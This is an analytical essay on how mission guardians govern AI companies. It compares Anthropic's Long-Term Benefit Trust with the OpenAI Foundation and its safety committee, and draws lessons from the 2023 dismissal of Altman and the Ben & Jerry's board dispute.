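A nominating committee normally looks for board candidates and recommends them to the stockholders. Daniela Amodei can help choose candidates for the three seats that stockholders elect. As one of seven members of Founder LLC, she can then help direct the 50.1% of the votes that elects them. Her seat on the committee probably adds little to the founders' power over those elections, because they could already defeat any candidate they disliked. It matters more if the committee also advises the trust on candidates for the Class T seats, because an executive would then be helping to find the directors who are supposed to supervise her and her brother.

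The exemption suits Anthropic poorly. Nasdaq relaxes its rules because a controlling holder with a lot of money at stake has good reason to watch the executives. The trust has no money at stake, and Anthropic has used the exemption to give an executive more influence over nominations. Anthropic could easily have formed a nominating committee of only independent directors, since it already has enough of them to fill two other committees.

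Ending the trust would probably not change Anthropic's status. If the founders' share carried more than half the votes for every director, Founder LLC would replace the trust as the controlling holder.

### How independent are the trustees?

The bar on owning stock addresses trustees' financial independence, but trustees can depend on a company in other ways. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He also called choosing five people to make such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

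The first trustees, whom the founders helped choose, were Shah, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Zach Robinson, who ran an effective altruist organisation. Only Shah remains. Turnover weakens the founders' direct influence, but the trustees they helped choose went on to choose others. Trustees elect their own successors without any outside vote, and people in that position tend to pick candidates they already like.

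The early trust also had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as cost-effectively as possible and has long worried about dangerous AI. TheWrap pointed out in 2023 that Anthropic's leaders were close to it too. Shared beliefs made the trustees more likely to take extreme risks seriously, but less likely to notice a mistake that everyone in their circle was making. Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs come from central banking, national security and physics, so the current trust should be better at noticing such mistakes.

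The trust has lost expertise in AI safety. Financial Express reports that Anthropic wants the trustees to have, between them, knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano, a former trustee, had made his career in AI safety research, and none of the four current trustees has. Thezvi thinks the trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

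Anthropic's case for Stubbs rests on his general scientific judgment. The company noted that he had written about how AI models may give different answers to the same question, a weakness for research that relies on them. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Daniela Amodei praised his commitment to data, evidence and scientific integrity. These are good reasons to appoint him. A physicist who has spent decades arguing about measurement errors may well ask better questions about a safety test than a banker would, but Stubbs would still be learning the subject from people who work for Anthropic.

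One defence of a trust of generalists is that its main job is to choose directors, which takes judgment of people more than technical knowledge. Independent AI safety experts are also hard to find, since so many of them work for AI developers, take money from them or hope to. Christiano himself joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. This defence would be more persuasive if the directors had the AI safety expertise that the trustees lacked, but Hastings, Narasimhan, Kreps and Liddell made their names in streaming, medicines, data software and corporate finance.

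Such a board would have to rely on Anthropic's own safety team to explain the danger of the hacking model, and the trustees would have to rely on the same team to judge how well the board had handled it. CNA reports that the trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and the effects of AI on society. An adviser without her own source of technical knowledge is most useful when the staff disagree openly and least useful when they have all missed the same problem.

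Empty seats have been a recurring problem. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and some months later the trust had not replaced either of them or filled a vacancy on the company's board. Anthropic said Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work and Christiano left to take a government job in AI safety, but these reasons don't explain the delay in finding successors.

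The trust had four members in October 2025, but *The Trust* lists only three in April 2026, when the trust gained its majority on the board. The three listed are Shah, Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who is no longer a trustee. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have chosen most of Anthropic's directors at that point. With the current four trustees, a 2–2 split under the same rule would leave the existing directors in place.

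## The foundation that appoints OpenAI's directors

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that develops and sells ChatGPT. Anthropic's trust, by comparison, elects four of that company's seven directors. One of the Foundation's committees can also halt the release of a model, a power that Anthropic's trustees lack. But the Foundation has a large financial stake in the company it supervises, and most of its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

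### From nonprofit to capped profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no stockholders and a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Bloomberg Law reported that the nonprofit controlled this subsidiary through a holding company owned by employees and investors. Microsoft had a minority stake and little say over who sat on the board.

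OpenAI also capped what investors could earn. With a cap of 100 times the investment, for example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit held only about 2% of the equity, according to 2023 reporting cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain is a campaign by AI policy advocates, and a former OpenAI employee was among those who signed the statement. According to the statement, the nonprofit had also reserved the right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell AGI.

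### Why the first restructuring plan changed

In September 2024, news broke that Sam Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control and take billions of dollars in equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Under the plan OpenAI published that December, a new PBC would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would keep a stake that press reports valued at about $30 billion, but it would have no more power than any other minority stockholder. OpenAI argued that it had to restructure to raise capital, and that a successful company would leave the nonprofit better funded.

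A nonprofit's directors cannot simply exchange control for money, because they hold its assets for a stated purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that control over the development of AGI was so important to OpenAI's purpose that giving it up would breach the directors' duty to the public. A charity that sells a hospital at a fair price can use the proceeds to pay for clinics, but OpenAI's nonprofit could not have used $30 billion to buy back the power to stop an unsafe release. OpenAI's argument about funding was reasonable for grants, but it did not address who would restrain the company if its own products became dangerous.

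The attorneys general of Delaware and California could act on that objection. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in his state. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial analysts. Her spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the state does not often intervene over a company's charter, and that such cases usually involve the business activities of nonprofit hospitals.

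OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" from both officials, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In a May 2025 letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control after consulting civic leaders and the two offices. The nonprofit would also become a significant shareholder in the new PBC.

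The critics replied that control of the board was not enough. The old subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission above everything else, whereas directors of an ordinary PBC only have to balance the mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the new company's directors would have no mission-first duty unless its charter imposed one. The final terms, which took effect on 28 October 2025, impose that duty only for safety and security. The table draws mainly on the group's comparison of the three arrangements.

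| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | A minority stockholder's vote | Appoints and removes directors; approves safety decisions |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity and all profits above the cap | About $30 billion in equity | 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more |
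| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | Almost none | Yes, through the Foundation and the agreements |

### How directors get and lose their seats

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the PBC, Microsoft owned about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, that only the Foundation holds. (Anthropic uses the same name for its non-voting shares.) So even if OpenAI issued enough new stock to halve the Foundation's 26%, the Foundation would still appoint the whole board.

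The Foundation can also remove a director at any time. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's charter lets other stockholders remove a director only by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other holders have 74% of the votes and need 66.7%, so about nine-tenths of their shares must support the motion. They cannot succeed without Microsoft, because the remaining holders have only 47%. On a board of nine, they could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation would then choose the replacements.

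Investors therefore cannot take over the board this way, but they could single out a director who kept arguing for expensive precautions. This risk would grow if new share sales diluted the Foundation's stake. If the Foundation held 15%, the other stockholders would need the votes of about 78% of their shares to overrule it, instead of 90%.

The Foundation has vetoes that protect its position. Under an agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) reached with OpenAI on 27 October, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create new stock that votes in director elections, except for some issues of its Class B shares.

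All these rights last only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and under the agreement the Foundation's own board decides whether to give them up. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that removes its appointment right. The notice gives the attorney general time to object or go to court, but the agreement does not require the state's approval for the change.

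### Safety decisions without regard to stockholders' money

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, so they could not cite investors' losses from delaying the hacking model in the earlier example. The California agreement also rules out "any other interest", so they could not cite the Foundation's losses as a stockholder either, even though that money might have paid for medical research.

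If an investor argued that this clause conflicts with the balancing duty, OpenAI would probably rely on section 141(a) of Delaware's company law, which lets a charter depart from the usual rules on a board's powers. The California agreement describes the clause as consistent with that section.

Directors can still consider money as a means to the mission. A director might argue that OpenAI needs the model's revenue to stay ahead of a less careful competitor, and someone reading the minutes might not be able to tell whether she was concerned about humanity or the share price.

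The clause also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. A decision to release the hacking model plainly counts, but lobbying against a safety law might not, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering such lobbying.

OpenAI also agreed that the PBC would follow the principles in the OpenAI Charter, a public statement separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it instead. A lawyer in Jennings's office called adopting the Charter "one of the key concessions". But the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concludes that it would have to be there to bind the PBC legally.

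### The committee that can halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require changes that reduce a model's risks and can halt a release even if the model falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The California agreement requires a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

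Stokel-Walker reports that Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If Altman approved the hacking model, the committee could tell the company to restrict it to vetted security firms or withhold it altogether. The committee could do this without first dismissing anyone or replacing a director, which Anthropic's trustees would have to do to stop a launch.

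It is less clear whether the committee could stop OpenAI from training a model or using it internally. The committee's oversight covers development, but the agreement explicitly mentions halting only the "release of models or AI systems". A September 2024 board resolution sets out the committee's authority in more detail. OpenAI has not published the resolution or the contract, though the attorney general is entitled to see the contract.

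Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The agreements bar the chair from the PBC's board, so Kolter is a director only of the Foundation. He can attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees but cannot vote. He must also receive everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, and any additional safety and security information they get. Without these rights, the company could keep him from learning about a problem until just before a launch.

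According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony shows that the company accepts some delays, but without knowing which models were delayed or for how long, outsiders cannot tell how much money the company gave up.

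Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined the committee in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation says he is one of its directors and a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

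Even expert directors need staff to supervise a company with thousands of employees. Under the California agreement, the PBC must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree about what is reasonable. By early September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive.

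Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, which the Foundation doesn't need to conduct itself. But a committee without its own staff has to rely on the company's researchers for evidence, as Anthropic's trustees do.

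The committee also answers to the rest of the Foundation's board, which could presumably narrow the committee's authority or replace its members. The board would have to notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but the California agreement does not mention notice for replacing members. If most of the Foundation's directors wanted a release to go ahead, they might be able to change the committee instead of openly defying it.

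### Attorneys general and stockholders as enforcers

Members of the public cannot enforce a PBC's purpose, but at OpenAI an attorney general can act for them by holding the Foundation's directors to their nonprofit duties. If the committee approved the hacking model for commercial reasons, for example, Jennings could ask a court to intervene. She could also act if the Foundation failed to remove directors who were undermining the mission.

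California can separately enforce its agreement in San Francisco's Superior Court. If the PBC withheld safety information from Kolter, the state could sue over that without having to prove that a release was reckless. The Foundation's mission committee must be available to meet with Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff must be available every quarter. The Foundation must notify the state of major changes, and the state may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine them.

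Stockholders act for themselves, and to enforce the balancing duty they need 2% of the shares, a stake worth about $10 billion when the restructuring closed. The Foundation could easily meet the threshold and has a mission-based reason to sue, but most of its directors would have to authorise a lawsuit against the company's board, on which they also sit.

Attorneys general have no shares to protect, but they are elected officials with many other responsibilities, and they can decide not to act. The introduction to California's agreement with OpenAI mentions the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that the company brings to the state, and the first term commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters there. A governor or voter worried about jobs might object if an attorney general stopped the company's most profitable release.

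Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and her review has changed OpenAI's plans once. She had unusual leverage during that review because OpenAI wanted her not to object to a transaction. An attorney general who suspects that the company was wrong to release a model will have to bring a case, probably with less information than the company has and after people have started using the model.

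### What the verdict against Musk settled

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued as a private plaintiff to challenge its restructuring. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The restructuring remained in place, and the Foundation kept its right to appoint the directors.

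The verdict concerned Musk's claims against OpenAI, in a case he brought before the agreements with the two states existed. It did not decide whether the Foundation's directors are meeting their duties now, how far the committee's powers extend, or whether the PBC has kept its promises to California and Delaware. The attorneys general can still raise those questions. The public also learned a good deal from the trial, because Kolter and Taylor testified about the Foundation's role.

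### Nearly the same people on both boards

Every Foundation director except Kolter joined the PBC's board when the restructuring closed. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together. In July 2026 it added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers. If nobody has left since June, the Foundation now has 11 directors, and nine of them make up the PBC's entire board.

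Directors who serve on both boards have to decide whether to remove themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor emerita at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the final settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals. But with so many directors on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." On her account, even honest directors could fail to supervise the PBC. After months of planning a product as PBC directors, they may find it hard to question its launch as Foundation directors.

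Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who studies mission guardians, worries about the opposite failure, in which directors impose huge losses on investors who have little power to stop them. He told Gioino that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023", when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Fried thinks the present directors, whom he says Altman selected, will probably do nothing drastic soon, but their successors might be less friendly to the company.

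Aprill's concern is more pressing today because the boards overlap. Separating them is the obvious remedy, but it would make Fried's concern more serious. A Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders would supervise the PBC more independently, and it would also be more willing to make a decision that investors hated.

Not For Private Gain adds that if the directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's appointment power protects them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. The appointment power can therefore defend the mission or simply keep the current directors in office, much as the founders' votes can at Anthropic.

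OpenAI and the attorneys general have offered several safeguards. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training, given by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, on their separate duties. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent of its management and free of relationships that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's own board decides who meets that test, so a director who runs one of the PBC's customers may still qualify.

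A firmer safeguard is the requirement that a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. Delaware requires two such directors within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano's appointment meets that requirement. California's agreement refers to "at least one current" director besides Kolter, which literally means that someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 had to give up a seat on the PBC's board. California might still accept Christiano, since someone who never served on the PBC's board is probably more independent of it than a director who has just left.

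Two votes out of 11 cannot remove a PBC director, but they could matter if the others were divided, for example over whether to dismiss Altman. Bylaws from October 2025 require two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which relays an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Before the change, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

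Altman is the only employee on the PBC's board, so dismissing him would take the votes of six of the other eight directors. If only five voted against him, he would stay. But those five also sit on the Foundation's board, where Kolter and Christiano could join them to make seven votes out of 11. If that board decides by simple majority, it could remove one of Altman's three supporters from the PBC's board. Five of the seven remaining non-employee directors could then dismiss him.

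The Foundation's stake in OpenAI creates a further conflict of interest. If the Foundation still owns 26%, it loses about $2.6 billion when OpenAI's value falls by $10 billion. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, has no financial stake in the company its trustees oversee. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A rise that large would make OpenAI worth more than $5 trillion, even without counting new shares.

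Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will make the Foundation favour speed over caution. The danger is probably smaller than it sounds because, according to OpenAI's description, the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years. A six-month delay in 2026 would not necessarily reduce the price in 2040, though a decision never to sell a certain kind of system might.

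### Altman's stake and a possible listing

Altman's equity in OpenAI is unclear. The 2024 reports of a stake worth billions concerned a plan that OpenAI later changed. OpenAI's ownership breakdown gives no separate figure for him. The company describes all equity holders as owning the same type of stock, with special voting rights only for the Foundation. If so, he has no supervoting shares like those of Musk or Zuckerberg, and his formal power comes from his job as chief executive and one vote on each board.

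OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Its prospectus would have to disclose Altman's holding and any special voting rights. This would partly address Aprill's complaint that outsiders cannot judge how well such a company is governed because it has to publish little. Listing would also make it much easier for stockholders to sue over the balancing duty, since they would need only $2 million in stock, as at Anthropic.

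OpenAI could also use the listing to give Altman extra votes. The Foundation would have to approve a new class of stock that could vote in director elections. Its veto does not expressly cover stock with extra votes only on other matters, such as mergers, although the directors it appoints would have to propose the charter amendment to create that stock.

Because the Foundation chooses OpenAI's whole board, OpenAI would probably be a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, as Anthropic is. It would have less use for the exemptions that come with that status, because the California agreement already requires a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit, pay and nominating committees. Altman therefore could not sit on the nominating committee, whereas Daniela Amodei sits on Anthropic's.

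New investors may ask for weaker Foundation rights before they buy. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreements because its structure was making it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the state's written consent, but the attorney general who receives a request to modify it may not be the one who negotiated it. The Foundation's directors would have to approve any weakening of its Class N rights, and most of them would also be taking the PBC public.

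## What happened when mission guardians used their power

A mission guardian is a person or body with the power to put a company's mission above its investors' wishes. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust are both guardians, but neither is known to have forced through a decision that staff and investors strongly opposed. Two boards have tried. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, and in 2021 the independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's moved to end its contract with an Israeli licensee. Both boards relied on powers in their companies' governing documents, but the results were roughly the opposite of what they wanted.

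### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit directors had about as much legal power as a board can have. They elected and removed one another, so no investor could vote them out, and they controlled the subsidiary that ran the business. The subsidiary warned its investors that they would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation" (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*).

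Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were outsiders. Brockman sided with Altman, so a majority to dismiss Altman required the votes of Sutskever and all three outsiders.

At noon on 17 November, OpenAI's board told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. In public, the board said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

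Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying it could be consistent with their mission. The reply was legally defensible because the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's purpose, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

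On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and assured all OpenAI employees of jobs. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

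The three directors who had not changed their minds were still a majority of the remaining board and could lawfully have refused to reinstate Altman. But they would then have governed a company of perhaps 70 people, with the rest of the staff working for its main supplier of computing power. On 22 November they agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and two new directors joined. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

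No court had overturned the dismissal, and no stockholder vote could have reversed it. Microsoft did not even have a vote on the board.

### Was it about safety?

Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. Former directors gave similar evidence around the time of the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, testifying that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino.

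However, such a board cannot easily separate safety from its trust in the chief executive. Outside directors depend largely on the chief executive to tell them what the company is building and how risky it is. If they stop believing what they are told, they can no longer supervise safety, even if no particular product worries them. OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. Toner said in December 2023 that the board's aim in firing Sam Altman had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission".

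Personal friction may have mattered too. Altman had clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter think safety was at least part of the motive, but acknowledge that the directors may simply have disliked Altman.

The OpenAI crisis is weaker evidence than it seems about whether guardians can hold back a dangerous product. The board fired a popular chief executive and would not explain its reasons in detail. Nobody asked the staff to accept a delay or showed them evidence of a hazard. A board that halted one model and published its reasons might keep more of its employees, though no board has yet tried this against a staff determined to go ahead.

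### Ben & Jerry's and its Israeli licensee

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the subsidiary a board with independent directors in nine of its 11 seats. These directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, so every employee ultimately reported to someone Unilever had chosen.

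For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say their objections in 2008 kept the chief executive from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

The Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's said that sales in those territories were inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so Zinger could not stop selling in the territories alone. The announcement also promised that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added those words against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned them.

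At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities; New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's stock. Fried and Reiter estimate that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within a short period, while Gioino estimates a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the licence decision, because Unilever reported disappointing results at about the same time. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but he had also been criticised over a failed deal with the drug company GSK.

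In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him permanent rights to the business in Israel and the territories under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names, but not the English trademarks. The directors had expected his licence to lapse within six months, and they sued Unilever over the transfer of ownership.

The directors did win some concessions. To settle that suit, Unilever promised $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups, and it later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or on helping them directly. The directors sued again in 2024, claiming that Unilever had broken its promises, which Unilever denied.

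In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, Magnum. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years of service, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned because they would not sign Magnum's code of conduct. Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

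Lawyers disagree about what went wrong. Fried and Reiter blame directors who answered to nobody. They also argue that the decision exceeded the board's powers, because the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainable farming and its articles required it to be nonpartisan. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, instead attributes the problem to a structure that exposed the subsidiary's mission to an unchecked parent company, which would mean the directors had too little power. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes, and many of the facts he and Reiter use come from the two sides' court filings.

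### The argument for letting investors remove guardians

From these two cases Fried and Reiter build an argument in five steps:

1. A mission such as benefiting humanity is open-ended, so a company cannot reward guardians for achieving it in the way it can reward an executive for raising profits.
2. Guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody, so nobody can replace them when their judgment is bad.
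3. Such guardians may do too much as well as too little, and impose large losses on investors.
4. The people they harm will fight back, and the fight may leave the mission worse off than if the guardians had done nothing.
5. If a large majority of investors can remove the guardians, the guardians can still push the company towards its mission, but fear of removal will stop them from going too far.

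Because guardians exist to sacrifice some profit, Fried and Reiter count only "double trouble" as failure, meaning that guardians hurt investors and also defeat their own purpose. At Ben & Jerry's, sales that the directors wanted to end can now continue indefinitely. At OpenAI, Altman stayed while most of the directors left. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later founded competing companies.

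An override therefore makes it practical for founders to appoint guardians, because investors can put money into the company knowing that they can override them. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately adopt guardians whom investors cannot remove. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati chose guardians of any kind for their new companies.

### How far two failures can carry the argument

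Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude companies such as Patagonia and Bosch, which have guardians but no outside investors. They also exclude the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk. The trust that controls Hershey exists to fund a school from the company's profits, so its interests are much the same as those of other stockholders.

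The exclusions are reasonable, but they remove most of the evidence that guardians can work. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) notes that foundations own or control companies in many European countries, and that researchers have found these companies relatively successful. Like those foundations, the OpenAI Foundation now pays for grants out of its stake in the company.

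Anthropic is the only one of the three companies with an override, and its lack of a public crisis is weak evidence that the override works. Ben & Jerry's guardians served for about 21 years before their public crisis and OpenAI's for more than four, which makes two crises in roughly 25 years. At that rate, a company would have a nearly four in five chance of getting through its first three years without a crisis, even without an override.

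Anthropic's trust also had little opportunity to cause a crisis, since it gained a majority of the board only in April 2026. Fried and Reiter count Daniela Amodei among the four directors it had elected by then, rather than Chris Liddell, who had seemed the likelier fourth. If she still holds one of those seats, dismissing her brother would require her vote or that of a director the trust did not elect. Before the listing, some board decisions also required either five of the seven votes or the approval of a particular director elected by investors. Fried and Reiter list several possible reasons why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, including its youth and the people involved, and say they don't know which is right.

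It is also unclear whether the OpenAI directors made the company less safe by firing Altman. That depends on what would have happened if they had kept him, and on whether safety researchers do less good at a new company than at their old one. Murati had signed the letter demanding Altman's return and stayed for months after he came back, so his return may not be why she left.

### Ice cream and AI

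Ben & Jerry's is an odd comparison for AI companies because the stakes for outsiders are so different. Where ice cream is sold affects few people's safety, but an AI model that helps criminals attack hospitals could harm strangers more than a falling share price harms investors. Fried and Reiter accept that AI may threaten humanity and that governments have limited ability to regulate it. They say they do not know whether giving OpenAI guardians whom investors cannot remove is good for society. Their case against such guardians is strongest as advice to investors.

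A decision to withhold a dangerous model would also be clearly within an AI guardian's mission. The Ben & Jerry's directors, by contrast, took a position on a conflict that their company's documents did not mention, which made it easier for Unilever to argue that they had exceeded their powers.

Other differences weaken the case for guardians at AI companies. If one AI developer gives up a profitable product, a competitor without guardians can build it, so a single careful board may cost its investors a lot of money while doing little to protect the public. Engineers can also take an abandoned project to another company or start their own, a risk that Ben & Jerry's directors did not face.

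### When investors would use an override

Any investor override has the same weakness as Anthropic's original terms. Investors will use it only against guardians who cost them a lot of money, so it removes protection when protection matters most. Fried and Reiter concede that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little.

They reply that investors are unlikely to remove guardians when humanity really is in danger, because investors would be in danger too. Those who were unmoved by the danger might still fear public anger or government intervention. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to back off before investors need to act.

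This reply works best when everyone can see the danger. The harder cases will be those where a safety team thinks an attack is likely and the sales staff disagree. Suppose a fund owns 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and a year's delay would cut the share price by a fifth. The fund would immediately lose $3 billion. If the delay prevented attacks that would have cost hospitals and their patients $500 billion, the fund would gain almost none of that, unless courts would have made the company pay. The fund's manager can therefore persuade herself that the safety team is exaggerating.

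With an override, Microsoft and the other large investors would probably have voted out OpenAI's directors, sparing the company several days near collapse. Altman would still have returned and his critics would still have left. At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever could have replaced the board in July 2021 and renewed the licence. The effect on sales would have been the same, with much less damage to Unilever. In both cases an override would have limited the harm to investors, but it would have helped the mission only if the threat of it had persuaded the directors to settle for less beforehand.

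Anthropic's terms have changed since Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026. A large majority of stockholders could then end the trust, but on one reading of the prospectus, that power now lies with the founders and employees. Their argument depends on giving the override to the people who stand to lose the most money. Public stockholders own far more of Anthropic than its founders do, yet they no longer appear to have a part in the override.

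### Guardians who give way slowly

Many critics worry instead that guardians will do too little. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described how public companies lose their social commitments under market pressure, a process they called "amoral drift." A bidder offers stockholders a premium and plans to make the company more profitable by abandoning those commitments. Each small stockholder may dislike the plan but knows that her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she takes the money. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate such bids and abandon the commitments themselves.

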